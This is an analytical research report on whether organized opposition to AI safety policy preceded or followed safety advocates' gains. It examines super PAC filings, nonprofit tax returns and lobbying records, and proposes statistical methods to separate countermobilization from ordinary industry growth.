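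The opposition seems to have moved first here too. The earliest large gifts that Citation Needed lists for Public First date from February 17, 2026, after Think Big had begun spending. Transformer's list of expenditures from March 9 to April 10 shows Think Big spending against Bores from March 11 and Jobs and Democracy PAC supporting him from April 3. The list covers only one month, but its order matches that of the registrations and gifts.

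The attacks may also have helped safety advocates raise money. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organizers attributed this to a backlash against the industry's spending on races like this one, Axios reported. Organizers have an interest in telling donors that a movement is growing. Still, both sides in the abortion conflict also used the threat from their opponents to raise money.

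Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but that does not show that Think Big's money decided the race, since more money supported Bores than opposed him. Win rates are also a poor measure of a network's influence. White points out that crypto super PACs raise their win rates by backing candidates who are almost certain to win anyway.

### Delaware companies and undisclosed donors

In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center accused American Mission and Think Big of hiding whom they were paying. Each had sent more than 94% of its spending to a single new company, Summit Ridge Media Group for American Mission and Lantern Production Consultants for Think Big. Both companies were formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025, used private mailboxes in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. The super PACs reported buying services as different as polling, television advertising and text messages from these companies.

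A super PAC must name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but it usually does not have to name its vendors' subcontractors. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, this exemption depends on whether the vendor is separate from the committee, negotiates with it independently and expects to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that the Delaware companies fail these tests and merely pass the money to the firms that do the work.

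*AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the super PACs deny wrongdoing. They may have a reasonable chance of winning. Three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss an earlier, similar complaint, partly because they thought the law required such disclosure only when a vendor was a mere conduit. By late October, Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny.

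Even if the complaint is correct, it does not change the order in which the two sides entered elections. It concerns the firms that received the money, and the filings still show who gave to the super PACs, when they gave and which candidates the advertisements supported or opposed. Researchers would lose a way to learn when particular consultants began work, which might have shown whether planning started before the Senate vote.

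Donations to the nonprofits Build American AI and Public First Action are harder to date because 501(c)(4) groups do not have to name their donors. According to NOTUS, the two groups can also run advertisements that praise or criticize a candidate's position on AI without reporting them to the FEC, as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". Their tax returns will eventually show annual totals, but not the donors' names or the exact dates of the gifts.

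The filings show less about when donors committed money on the safety side. Nearly all of Leading the Future's super PAC money came from five named donors, who gave on known dates. When Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, Anthropic's $20 million was the only large gift that a donor had made public. FEC records show when Public First Action passed money to its super PACs, but not when it received that money or from whom. Some of its donors could have committed money well before the first super PAC registered. But for the safety side to have moved first, they would have to have planned their entry into elections before mid-August 2025, which is unlikely for a network that set out to counter Leading the Future.

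## Think-tank and advocacy group budgets

Nonprofits on both sides have to publish annual tax returns, but their total budgets are poor evidence of when the opposition organized. The combined income of three established groups that later opposed AI rules peaked in 2022, when AI safety was barely a policy issue, and halved the next year. The returns are more useful for studying groups founded to work on AI. The Center for AI Safety already had millions of dollars in 2022, while the Abundance Institute, a think tank critical of AI regulation, first appears in the returns in 2024.

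### What a Form 990 shows

Ballotpedia's *IRS Form 990* describes the form as an information return, because its filers pay no income tax. The form lists a nonprofit's income, its spending by type, its leaders' pay, its largest contractors and the grants it made. The 2024 return of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, is typical. The entries below come from Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes tax data.

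| Part of the return | Action Fund's entry for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Income | $3,577,153 |
| Spending | $2,394,762 |
| Staff costs | $570,202, for four employees |
| Fees to outside lobbyists | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $476,914 |
| Grants made | None |
| Main activities | Lobbying, research and events; co-sponsored SB 1047 |
| Donors | Names and amounts withheld |

The mention of SB 1047 is unusually helpful because it ties some of that year's spending to a safety bill, but it doesn't show how much the group spent on the bill.

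The line for lobbying fees on a group's tax return can leave out part of its lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group, entered $467,500 there for 2024, according to Civic Intelligence. That is exactly what ARI paid two lobbying firms, so it leaves out the time of ARI's own lobbyists. A lobbying report that ARI filed with the U.S. Senate (2024) shows $230,000 of expenses, apparently for one quarter. Four quarters at that rate would total $920,000, about twice the figure on the tax return.

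Income can be misleading too, because many nonprofits record a gift when the donor promises it. ARI reported income of $5.2 million in 2024, but $3.1 million of that was still an unpaid pledge at the end of the year, so more than half of the reported income was not available to use against its opponents in 2024. ARI had only about $30,000 in net assets without donor restrictions.

Very small groups disclose less. According to ProPublica's *Netchoice*, an organization with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, and one with less than $50,000 in revenue only has to send the tax authorities an electronic postcard. Tax filings can therefore contain little information about a group's first year.

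### When the returns come out

A nonprofit's tax return is due four and a half months after its accounting year ends, and an extension adds six months. For calendar 2025, the extended deadline was November 16, 2026. The *Annual and Financial Reports* page of the Human Rights Foundation, a nonprofit with no part in the AI debate, has a 2025 return with that date. The *Form 990* (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, covers calendar 2024 and came out in November 2025.

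At that pace, the public could wait more than 22 months to learn of a gift made in January. ARI's lobbying report, by contrast, appeared on October 17, 2024, about two and a half weeks after the quarter ended. Because Form 990 returns take so long to appear, those for 2025 are only now becoming available. That year included the moratorium fight, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the launch of both election networks, whose nonprofit arms also file Form 990.

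Accounting years differ as well. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta has funded, ends its year on October 31. Its 2023 year began a month before the release of ChatGPT and ended the day after Biden signed his executive order, so almost nothing in that return could be a response to the order. Its 2024 year covers SB 1047 from introduction to veto. A table that compares American Edge with groups that use calendar years is misaligned by up to two months.

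Some figures within a single return also cover different periods. Intellispect's *American Edge* lists the group's five largest contractors for the year to October 2023. Their fees add up to $43.7 million, more than the group's total spending of $30.4 million, probably because filers report contractors' pay on Form 990 by calendar year, which here means 2022. A researcher could easily take these fees as evidence of a campaign in 2023, but most or all of the work was done before AI regulation was a serious prospect.

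### Finding the donors

Like most nonprofits' returns, the public copy of the Action Fund's tax return does not identify donors. Every field for a contributor's name, address and gift reads "RESTRICTED". But foundations must list their grants on their own returns, so researchers can search those returns for the recipient's name.

Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety from nine funders in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $9.2 million of that. Impala, another nonprofit database, lists a grant of more than $2.9 million to ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. If ARI recorded the full grant in 2024, it made up more than half of ARI's income that year.

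The method does not identify every donor. More than a fifth of the $13.0 million came from organizations such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which mostly pass on money for individual donors. Their tax returns list the recipient but not the donor who chose it.

Companies leave a bigger gap in the record because they don't file Form 990 at all. American Edge's first return shows a single $4 million donation. Competition Policy International's *Meta donated to lobby to fight antitrust bills* reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, linked the donation to Meta, then called Facebook, only because the company had told the Washington Post around the same time that it had contributed. The next return shows $34 million from an anonymous donor. A person who worked with American Edge told CNBC that this donor was also Facebook, in a report that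 Newsio republished.

Foundations have paid for much of the safety side's work, while companies pay for much of the opposition's, so tax returns reveal more about the safety groups' donors. Counting only identifiable gifts would therefore overstate how well and how early the safety side was funded relative to its opponents.

A donor's identity is also weak evidence of what a group wants. OpenAI's nonprofit parent gave the Center for AI Safety $333,333 in 2024 for "Research to ensure AI Safety". That year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which the center's Action Fund co-sponsored.

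### Brulle's study of climate groups

The best-known attempt to measure organized opposition from tax returns is Robert Brulle's 2014 study of groups opposed to climate policy, *Institutionalizing Delay*. Brulle collected income data for 91 think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations from 2003 to 2010, then matched it with grants from 140 foundations. The groups had a combined income of just over $900 million a year. The grants he could identify came to about $64 million a year, or 7% of that income.

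Some newspapers reported that conservative groups were spending up to a billion dollars a year to oppose action on climate change. Critics objected that Brulle had counted whole budgets, including those of the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, which also work on taxes, defense, health care and other issues. Brulle replied that $900 million was the groups' total income and that he had not claimed they spent it all on climate. He had also noted in the study that most of the organizations worked on several issues.

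His reply is fair. A group with a large general budget can pay for offices, press staff and contacts in Congress, all of which help when it takes up a new cause. Total income is therefore a useful measure of the resources the opposition could draw on, but it can't show when the groups began using them to oppose AI safety policy, which is the question here.

### Budgets on both sides

The table gives income in millions of dollars. American Edge's years end in October.

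| Group | Earliest record | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critics of AI rules** | | | | | | | |
| NetChoice | 2010 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 15.3 | 22.6 | – |
| Chamber of Progress | 2020 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 29.9 | 8.7 | 9.7 | – |
| American Edge | 2019 | 4.0 | 34.0 | 47.5 | 31.9 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| Abundance Institute | 2024 | – | – | – | – | 7.1 | – |
| **Safety groups** | | | | | | | |
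| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | – | – | 6.7 | – | – | – |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | – | – | – | 0.7 | 3.6 | – |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | – | – | – | 0.5 | 5.2 | – |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | 2024 | – | – | – | – | 4.6 | – |

NetChoice's figures come from ProPublica up to 2023 and from Impala's *NetChoice* for 2024. The other critics' figures come from ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress*, Grantable's *American Edge* and Civic Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's figure comes from Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*. The other safety groups' figures, including those from ARI's first return, come from Civic Intelligence.

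Only some of these groups have clear positions on particular bills. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, both trade groups for technology companies, opposed SB 1047. The Abundance Institute supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports that American Edge ran more than 150 Facebook ads against AI regulation between February and June 2024, but that the ads did not name the "misguided legislation" they opposed. American Edge is clearly hostile to AI rules in general, but the ads don't tie it to SB 1047.

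On the safety side, ARI opposed the moratorium. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's position on SB 1047 is clear from its tax return, which gives the group's purpose as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI. Its website now puts more weight on American leadership and national security, so a researcher who classified the group from the current website might not recognize it as a sponsor of SB 1047.

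#### The established critics peaked before the AI debate

NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and American Edge together took in $111.5 million in 2022. That fell to $55.9 million in 2023, the year Biden signed his executive order on AI, and was $56.4 million in 2024, the year of SB 1047. Applying Brulle's method to these three groups without adjustment would make opposition to AI safety rules appear to have peaked in 2022, before any such rules existed.

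Antitrust probably explains the peak. Congress was then considering bills to restrain the largest technology companies, and American Edge was campaigning against the bills. After they failed, the groups' donors had less reason to give.

The three groups' income in 2024 was nearly eight times its 2020 level but half its 2022 level, so the trend depends on the starting year. Neither comparison measures the groups' work on AI, so the rise since 2020 does not by itself show that they were responding to AI policy.

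The three groups' spending rose 27%, from about $50 million in 2023 to $64 million in 2024, although their income barely changed. Most of the increase came from NetChoice, which spent $8.3 million more. American Edge's income fell, but it drew on its savings to spend $3.5 million more. The increase could be a reaction to the executive order or to state bills, but it could also reflect an election-year campaign on any subject. American Edge spent at most $190,000 on the Facebook ads about AI, or about half a percent of its budget that year. The ads were only part of its work on AI, which also included opinion articles and sponsored newsletters.

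American Edge's chief executive, Doug Kelly, told Transformer that the group's campaign was informing people about China's plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader. The group could believe this and still have chosen the timing because of a bill, but its tax returns don't show whether it did. Its return for the year to October 2023 shows nothing for lobbying fees or advertising and $28.8 million for "other" services.

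#### The safety groups are newer and narrower

Total budgets are a better measure of AI spending for most safety groups because these groups work on little besides AI. ARI's 2024 return lists program spending of $1.4 million on lobbying and advocacy, $0.5 million on policy research and $0.2 million on communications and coalitions, nearly all of it concerning AI. NetChoice's budget also covers social media, children's safety and lawsuits over free speech, so its total is not directly comparable with ARI's.

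The safety groups' growth rates mean little. Civic Intelligence calculates that ARI's income rose 945% in 2024 and its spending more than 11,000%. But ARI started in 2023 and spent only $23,064 that year, so almost any real activity in 2024 would have produced an enormous percentage increase.

Affiliated groups also have to be counted together. ARI has a sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, with the same president, former congressman Brad Carson. In 2024 the charity took in $4.6 million but had no employees, according to Civic Intelligence. Counting only ARI would miss almost half of the pair's combined income of $9.9 million. A search for declared affiliates would miss the connection, because the charity answered "no" on its return when asked if it had any legally related organizations. The evidence for the connection is the groups' shared officers and a debt of $110,283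 between them.

The Center for AI Safety received $6.7 million in 2022, before most of its policy work, and spent only $0.8 million that year. Cause IQ describes it as running research workshops, a technical competition and a fellowship for philosophers. Counting the full $6.7 million as money for AI regulation would repeat the mistake that Brulle's critics complained of.

Adding the center's income to the grants on its funders' returns would also count some money twice. Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its giving, dated a $5.16 million grant to the center to November 2022. Good Ventures' return lists a payment of the same amount in 2023. The center probably counted the grant as income in 2022, so the same money would appear in both years.

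### What could link a rise in income to AI

NetChoice's income rose by 48% in 2024, from $15.3 million to $22.6 million. Because NetChoice opposed SB 1047 that year, someone could take the increase as evidence of a countermovement without looking further.

NetChoice's grants suggest another cause for its budget increase. Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* shows that NetChoice's largest grant to another nonprofit in 2024 was $580,000 to Patriot Voices, a conservative group that opposed the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed the bill 91–3 that year. NetChoice was also fighting state social media laws in court, including in a case that reached the Supreme Court. Either campaign could account for much of the increase, although the grant was under 3% of NetChoice's spending.

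Three kinds of evidence could connect the extra money to AI. The first is the stated purpose of gifts and grants. A donor's return might describe a grant to NetChoice as support for work on AI legislation, but this is unlikely because most of its donors are companies. Even foundations often write only "general support", as Good Ventures did for both of its grants to the Center for AI Safety. The label can also be wrong. ARI's sister charity described a $935,000 grant to the Aspen Institute as "general support", but elsewhere in the return it said it had reviewed a proposal and attended the events the grant paid for.

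Hiring is better evidence because it has a date and costs money. NetChoice's 2023 return lists ten paid officers and employees, including a policy counsel, a policy manager and a litigation associate, but none has AI in their title. The return covers only the best-paid employees, so archived copies of the group's staff page would give a fuller list. If NetChoice hired a director of AI policy in spring 2024, the job notice would show when the group expected to do more on AI. The absence of a new title would prove little, because staff with broader titles could also have worked on AI.

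A group's publications and testimony can show how it divided its attention. Suppose AI was the subject of 10% of NetChoice's articles, letters and testimony in 2023 and 20% in 2024. Applying those shares to its spending of $13.2 million and $21.5 million would give $1.3 million and $4.3 million for AI. AI would then account for about $3 million of the $8.3 million increase in total spending. This estimate is crude, because a lawsuit costs far more than an article and some of the AI work would concern copyright or deepfakes, but it would be far closer to the truth than attributing the whole increase to AI.

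The same evidence would help date the start of NetChoice's work on AI. If its articles about AI began in early 2023 and the hiring followed a year later, NetChoice would have taken up the issue before it had the extra money. If both began within a few weeks of SB 1047's introduction, it would be much more likely that NetChoice was reacting to the bill.

### Which side had money first

Some safety groups had large donors well before ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, Politico reported in 2024. At that value, the gift was about six times what NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and American Edge took in together in 2022. The institute also works on nuclear weapons and other dangers, and it did not spend most of the money on lobbying. But a shortage of funds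 can't explain the timing of its campaigns after 2021.

Philanthropists were also paying for AI expertise inside the government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the arrangement could shift lawmakers' attention toward extreme risks and away from harms AI was already causing. Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that the fellows were there to promote a funder's agenda.

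Industry later spent money in a similar way. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The timing is consistent with industry responding to the safety side, but the companies may simply have wanted Congress to have more staff who understood their products. Paying for a fellow also differs from paying for a lobbyist, because a fellow answers to the office where they work.

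Among opponents of AI safety rules, the Abundance Institute is the best candidate for a group created in response to AI policy. Its only tax return is for 2024, after Biden's executive order on AI and during the fight over SB 1047. But it aims to remove obstacles to new technologies in general, not only to oppose safety rules, and its work with the University of Utah was to start with AI, according to the university's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. Its founder, Christopher Koopman, had previously run another Utah think tank that favored light regulation of technology. The new organization may therefore have given existing opponents of regulation a larger budget and a new subject.

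## Separating organized opposition from ordinary industry growth

NetChoice's income rose by about half in the year it opposed SB 1047, and much of that increase may have had nothing to do with AI. Similarly, more than three times as many organizations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025 as in 2022, but part of that rise is baseline growth that would have happened even if safety advocates had won nothing. The totals don't separate this growth from lobbying above the baseline.

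Researchers therefore have to estimate the baseline, but no study published by early December 2026 appears to have done so for AI. Public Citizen, OpenSecrets and Bloomberg Government have counted AI lobbying without testing what caused it. Existing records would support at least four tests, though each can mislead.

### Defining the excess

The aim is to measure how much actual AI lobbying exceeded what ordinary industry growth alone would have produced, but nobody can observe that baseline.

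Part of the baseline is known, however. The voluntary commitments of July 21, 2023 were the first gain of any kind for AI safety policy, so all growth before that date belongs to the baseline. OpenSecrets counted 235 organizations lobbying on AI in the second quarter of 2023, compared with 158 in all of 2022, so at least 77 organizations had started lobbying on AI before there was any gain to react to.

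Taken strictly, this definition also counts reactions to threats as part of the baseline. SB 1047 was vetoed, so a company that hired a lobbyist to stop it would have hired one even in a world where safety advocates won nothing. To measure these reactions, a researcher needs a lower baseline, which is the growth that would have occurred if nobody had proposed binding safety rules. The difference between the two baselines is the lobbying that proposals alone produced. Researchers who use different baselines could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the opposition was a reaction.

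The excess also doesn't measure opposition alone, because safety groups and companies such as Anthropic may lobby more after a gain too. It would be better to do the subtraction separately for clients with a documented position against a safety rule and for everyone else.

Lobbying counts leave out most of the people companies employ to work on policy. Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, used the text of more than 100,000 job listings to classify the work of roughly 100 million people, and identified more than 250,000 in policy roles in the United States. They estimate that corporate policy teams are, very roughly, 13 times the size of lobbying teams. If an AI developer responded to a bill by hiring ten policy analysts and no lobbyists, its lobbying count would not change. But companies seem to use policy staff and lobbyists together, so lobbying is probably a fair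 guide to whether a company responded, though not to how much.

### How much of the rise happened inside the existing workforce

The totals that Tanglis and O'Grady published for Public Citizen show that the lobbying industry did not grow enough to account for the rise in AI lobbyists.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported AI work | 1,332 | 3,570 | +2,238 |
| All other federal lobbyists | 11,331 | 10,129 | −1,202 |
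| All federal lobbyists | 12,663 | 13,699 | +1,036 |

The workforce grew by just 8% in three years, adding 1,036 positions. Even if all of those positions had gone to AI, they would account for only 46% of the rise of 2,238. The rest must be AI work added to existing positions.

The totals don't show how many lobbyists switched to AI from other subjects, because people enter and leave lobbying all the time. The number could be anything from zero to 3,570. It would be zero if 2,238 newcomers registered to work on AI while 1,202 lobbyists who had never worked on it retired. It would be 3,570 if every AI lobbyist of 2025 had been lobbying on something else in 2022, and the 1,332 AI lobbyists of 2022 had all left or moved to other subjects.

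The filings name individual lobbyists, so a researcher could narrow this range by looking up the AI lobbyists of 2025 in the 2022 reports. That would take some care, since the same person can be listed as Robert in one report and Bob in the next.

A lobbyist who switches to AI issues may be doing new work. Greta Joynes, who chairs the telecommunications and technology practice at the lobbying firm Brownstein, told Bloomberg Government, "Two years ago, I was not talking about AI issues," but said she now does so every day. Relabeling changes only how the work is described. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that AI was already part of issues such as autonomous vehicles before most people knew it by name. If a hospital association that had lobbied on diagnostic software for years started calling it AI in 2023, it would be counted as a new AI client even though its lobbying had not changed.

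Relabeled lobbying belongs in the baseline, and comparing a client's successive reports can help identify it. If "artificial intelligence" replaces an older phrase while the bills, lobbyists and spending stay about the same, the client has probably relabeled its existing work. The client has probably added new work if AI appears alongside the old subjects and the report lists new lobbyists. Relabeling can explain at most part of the growth in AI lobbying, because the more than 100 organizations that hired their first lobbyists in early 2026 had no earlier lobbying of their own to relabel.

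Separating new work from old would still not identify the opposition. A company that wanted to defeat a safety bill could assign a lobbyist it had employed for ten years, and a new client might only want a Pentagon contract.

### Scaling lobbying by the size of the industry

Extending the earlier trend is the simplest way to estimate a baseline, but it can't separate the effects of ChatGPT's release from those of the safety advocates' first gains. AI lobbying was flat from 2020 to 2022, so a straight line through those years predicts about 1,350 AI lobbyists in 2025 and makes almost the whole increase look like excess. The trend reflects neither development, because ChatGPT came out only a month before the flat period ended and the advocates' first gains came after the period ended.

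A better baseline would grow with the AI industry, which means comparing the lobbying series with annual figures for AI revenue or investment. If lobbying grew at the same rate as the industry until a serious bill or a new law appeared, then grew faster, especially among known opponents, that would favor countermobilization over ordinary growth as the explanation.

The estimate of how much lobbying exceeds ordinary industry growth depends heavily on how much the industry grew. According to Bloomberg Government, outside firms' income from AI lobbying rose from about $30 million a year in 2019–2022 to almost $130 million in 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that AI revenue doubled over that time. Proportional growth would have brought lobbying income to about $60 million, leaving an excess of about $70 million. If revenue quadrupled instead, the baseline would be about $120 million and the excess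 about $10 million. Sales of AI software, sales of chips and spending on data centers have probably grown at different rates, so a researcher could get either result, depending on which of these measures they chose.

Proportional growth is also a doubtful assumption, since population ecology predicts that lobbying grows more slowly than the industry. A more general formula is

baseline = starting level × (growth in the industry)^e

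where *e* is 1 if lobbying grows in proportion to the industry and less than 1 if it grows more slowly. If the industry quadruples and *e* is 0.5, lobbying only doubles. The baseline then falls from $120 million to $60 million, and the excess rises from $10 million to $70 million with no change in the data.

Earlier technologies such as cloud computing or smartphones could provide an estimate of *e*, since their makers also built Washington offices as they grew. But those companies were also fighting regulation, over privacy and competition for instance, so their lobbying doesn't show how much an industry lobbies when it isn't under threat. Most clients that lobby on AI are also outside the AI industry. How much insurers and hospitals lobby on AI should depend more on how widely they use it than on what its developers earn.

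### Comparing firms that a bill would bind with similar firms

A safety bill usually covers only some companies, so lobbying by the companies it leaves out can serve as a baseline for ordinary industry growth. The method, which economists call difference-in-differences, compares the change in lobbying between the two groups. It requires records of each firm's lobbying before and during the fight over the bill, and a comparison group that faced the same market, news and politicians.

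| | AI lobbyists in the year before the bill | AI lobbyists while the bill is pending | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms the bill would bind | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Five similar firms it would not bind | 20 | 30 | +10 |

The covered firms added 30 lobbyists, and the other firms, which faced no new rule, added 10. If the covered firms would have added 10 without the bill, the excess attributable to it is 20. A simple before-and-after comparison of the covered firms would include all 30.

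The covered firms started with twice as many lobbyists, though, so it may be fairer to compare percentages. If the covered firms had grown by 50%, as the comparison group did, they would have gone from 40 lobbyists to 60, and the excess would be 10. Choosing firms that start at about the same size avoids most of this problem.

The next step is to check whether the covered firms were already growing faster. Suppose they had added 15 lobbyists in the year before the bill, while the comparison firms had added 5. The gap was already widening by 10 a year, so half of the apparent excess of 20 would have come without the bill. Mistaking existing growth for opposition is a serious risk for AI, because the firms that safety bills cover are the largest developers, some of which have been among the fastest-growing companies in the country.

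The evidence would clearly favor countermobilization if the two groups grew at similar rates for several years, then diverged when the bill appeared. They should also start to converge after the bill's defeat, unless the covered firms expected another bill.

SB 1047 is an obvious candidate for comparing lobbying by firms that a bill would bind with lobbying by other firms. But it would have bound only a few developers, so one company's decision to open a Sacramento office could produce the whole difference. The comparison firms may have reacted as well. Many AI startups feared that later bills would reach them, and Andreessen Horowitz fought SB 1047 although the bill would not have bound it directly. If both groups reacted, the difference between them understates the reaction and could even be zero.

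Companies bound by a bill also don't necessarily oppose it. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, describes two studies of companies facing climate legislation. Kim, Urpelainen and Yang found that electric utilities with a lot of natural gas capacity lobbied for the legislation, while those with a lot of coal capacity lobbied against it. Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch found that the companies with the lowest and highest emissions lobbied heavily, while those in between spent little. A comparison group of companies likely to gain from a bill would therefore also lobby heavily, making it harder to detect the reaction of companies likely to lose. The same could happen with an AI bill if the comparison group included companies that sell safety testing.

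### Tracking the language of safety rules

A researcher could also count the entries in the filings' free text that use phrases specific to safety rules, such as "frontier model" or "catastrophic risk", and divide by the number that mention AI at all. General growth in AI lobbying raises both numbers without changing the ratio. If the ratio jumped when a safety bill advanced, and the increase came from clients who were known opponents, that would favor organized opposition over ordinary growth as the explanation. The Senate publishes the filings for free in a form that a computer can search.

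cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, tried to sort real AI filings by topic in this way and ran into trouble. The author, who was working at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, found that "safety" can refer to protecting children from harmful content or to controlling misaligned AI, and a large technology company may well lobby on both. "Preemption" was worse. Nearly all the matches from before mid-2025 concerned financial institutions, because few people were yet discussing federal preemption of state AI laws. Those false matches would make the starting level too high and the later growth too small.

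Filers also put many issues into one entry. In late 2024 Microsoft paid the lobbying firm West Front Strategies $60,000, and a single entry in the firm's report covered AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and other issues. Other parts of the report covered antitrust and patents. The report doesn't show how much time the lobbyists spent on AI.

Requiring a safety phrase and "AI" to appear in the same entry would remove most of the bankers' entries. It would not help with the children's safety bills, which a person would have to read and sort. Filers who describe their lobbying vaguely never add to the count of safety phrases. If OpenAI writes only "artificial intelligence" regardless of the issue, a campaign against a safety bill would slightly lower the ratio, because it would add only to the denominator.

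The wording of lobbying reports can also change when the lobbying itself does not. Lobbyists tend to copy words from the bills they work on, so a new bill that defines "frontier developer" could put that phrase into dozens of reports from clients who had been discussing the same subject under another name. A researcher can guard against this by fixing the list of phrases in advance, including older phrases with similar meanings, and following the same clients over time, though this may leave a small sample.

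### Looking for jumps when nothing happened

If opponents' registrations rise after the introduction of a safety bill, a researcher should check whether they also rise after ordinary dates. This needs exact dates, such as the effective dates on federal registrations. Suppose that opponents filed 12 more registrations in the 60 days after a bill's introduction than in the 60 days before. The researcher repeats the calculation for 100 dates chosen at random. If only two of them show a rise that large, the date of the bill is unusual, which favors countermobilization. If 40 of them do, the rise was probably part of the general trend. (These numbers are invented too.)

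Finance researchers use the same check. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* examines how the signing of the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, a 2007 law that tightened lobbying rules, affected the share prices of companies that lobby heavily. Their returns were 0.7% lower than expected over the three days around the signing and 1.4% lower over 21 days. The researchers found no consistent pattern around random dates, so the lower returns probably had something to do with the law.

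Lobbying is harder to test this way because it varies with the budget calendar. *Budgets and the timing, intensity, and composition of interest group lobbying* uses all the available spending data from the American states, covering up to 25 years, and finds that lobbying rises substantially while legislators are writing the budget. Even groups with little at stake in the budget lobby more then, and business groups account for most of the change. SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, and its first months in the legislature overlapped with California's budget season. Some businesses would have increased their lobbying that spring even without the bill.

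Lobbying in Washington follows a similar cycle. Conway and colleagues found that large companies' lobbying spending tends to rise in the parts of the presidential cycle when policymaking is most active. A rise in 2025, the first year of a new administration, is therefore weaker evidence of a reaction than the same rise would be in a quieter year. Comparison dates should fall at the same time of year, such as February 7 of other years for SB 1047.

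The bigger problem is that few weeks since 2023 have passed without an AI policy event. A date with no event in Washington may be the day a committee in Albany voted on a bill. If many of the supposedly empty dates had real events, they would show jumps too, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the jump after SB 1047 was ordinary.

Growth in AI lobbying can also be compared with growth in lobbying on other subjects in the same year. Bloomberg Government reported that filings on trade rose 42% from 2024 to 2025, filings on taxes 20%, on manufacturing 18% and on defense 14%. The number of clients lobbying on AI rose 25% that year, by Tanglis and O'Grady's count. The comparison is rough because one series counts filings and the other counts clients, but AI lobbying grew more slowly than trade lobbying, whose growth AI safety advocates can hardly have caused, and not much faster than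 lobbying on taxes. A reaction to safety policy therefore isn't needed to explain the overall growth in AI lobbying in 2025, although that growth could include a smaller reaction among opponents.

### Lead-lag tests

Economists' standard method for checking whether changes in one series tend to come before changes in another is the Granger test. *Estimation of Several Political Action Effects of Energy Prices* (2015) explains that one variable "Granger-causes" another if its past values provide information about the other's future values. Despite its name, the test shows only whether one variable helps predict another, not whether it causes it.

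For AI, a researcher would first predict the number of opponents lobbying this quarter from the numbers in the previous two quarters. The next step is to add the number of safety bills that advanced in those two quarters:

lobbying now = a + b₁(lobbying one quarter ago) + b₂(lobbying two quarters ago) + c₁(bills one quarter ago) + c₂(bills two quarters ago) + error

If past bills don't help predict lobbying, c₁ and c₂ should both be close to zero. If they improve the prediction by more than chance would explain, bills Granger-cause lobbying. The researcher then swaps the two series to see whether past lobbying helps predict bills.

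Federal filings from the first quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2026 give only 27 quarterly data points. The first two lack the earlier quarters the equation needs, which leaves 25 from which to estimate five numbers. Lobbying was also flat in the first 12 quarters, so nearly all the useful variation comes from the last 15. With so little data, the test could easily miss a real reaction, and one unusual quarter could produce a false positive.

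Firms also anticipate events. If developers hired lobbyists in the autumn of 2023, after Wiener published his outline of SB 1047, they began lobbying a quarter or two before he introduced the bill. A Granger test would then suggest that lobbying led to the bill, even though the developers were preparing for it. Dating the threat from the outline would fix this case, but most threats don't begin with a public document.

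Fast reactions cause the opposite problem. In Colorado, most organizations that reported lobbying on the 2024 AI bill did so within two weeks of its introduction. In quarterly data, the bill and the lobbying would usually fall in the same quarter, so a test based on earlier quarters would find no link between them.

A significant result might not show who started a conflict either. The energy study, which also had a short series and used only two lags, found that energy prices helped predict two types of congressional hearings and that each type of hearing helped predict the other. Opposing movements that have reacted to each other for years could easily produce the same two-way result, whichever came first.

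#### The European Parliament's door passes

The closest existing test of timing is Berkhout and colleagues' study of European Parliament door passes. They saved copies of the public register about every two months from 2007 to 2009 and found 6,033 organizations on it. They randomly sampled 1,300 of these and recorded each one's policy areas from its website. They then used Granger tests with two lags to compare the number of organizations in each area with the number of EU laws adopted there.

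Although the register gave fairly precise dates, the researchers combined the copies into quarters and had only 12 points for each area. They found significant results in nine of 64 areas, but they tested most areas in both directions, so about six significant results would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Some of the results were also odd. In egg and sugar policy, for example, more registered lobbyists predicted less legislation in the following quarter. When the researchers grouped the areas into broader fields, only the internal market showed a significant order, with legislation coming before lobbyists.

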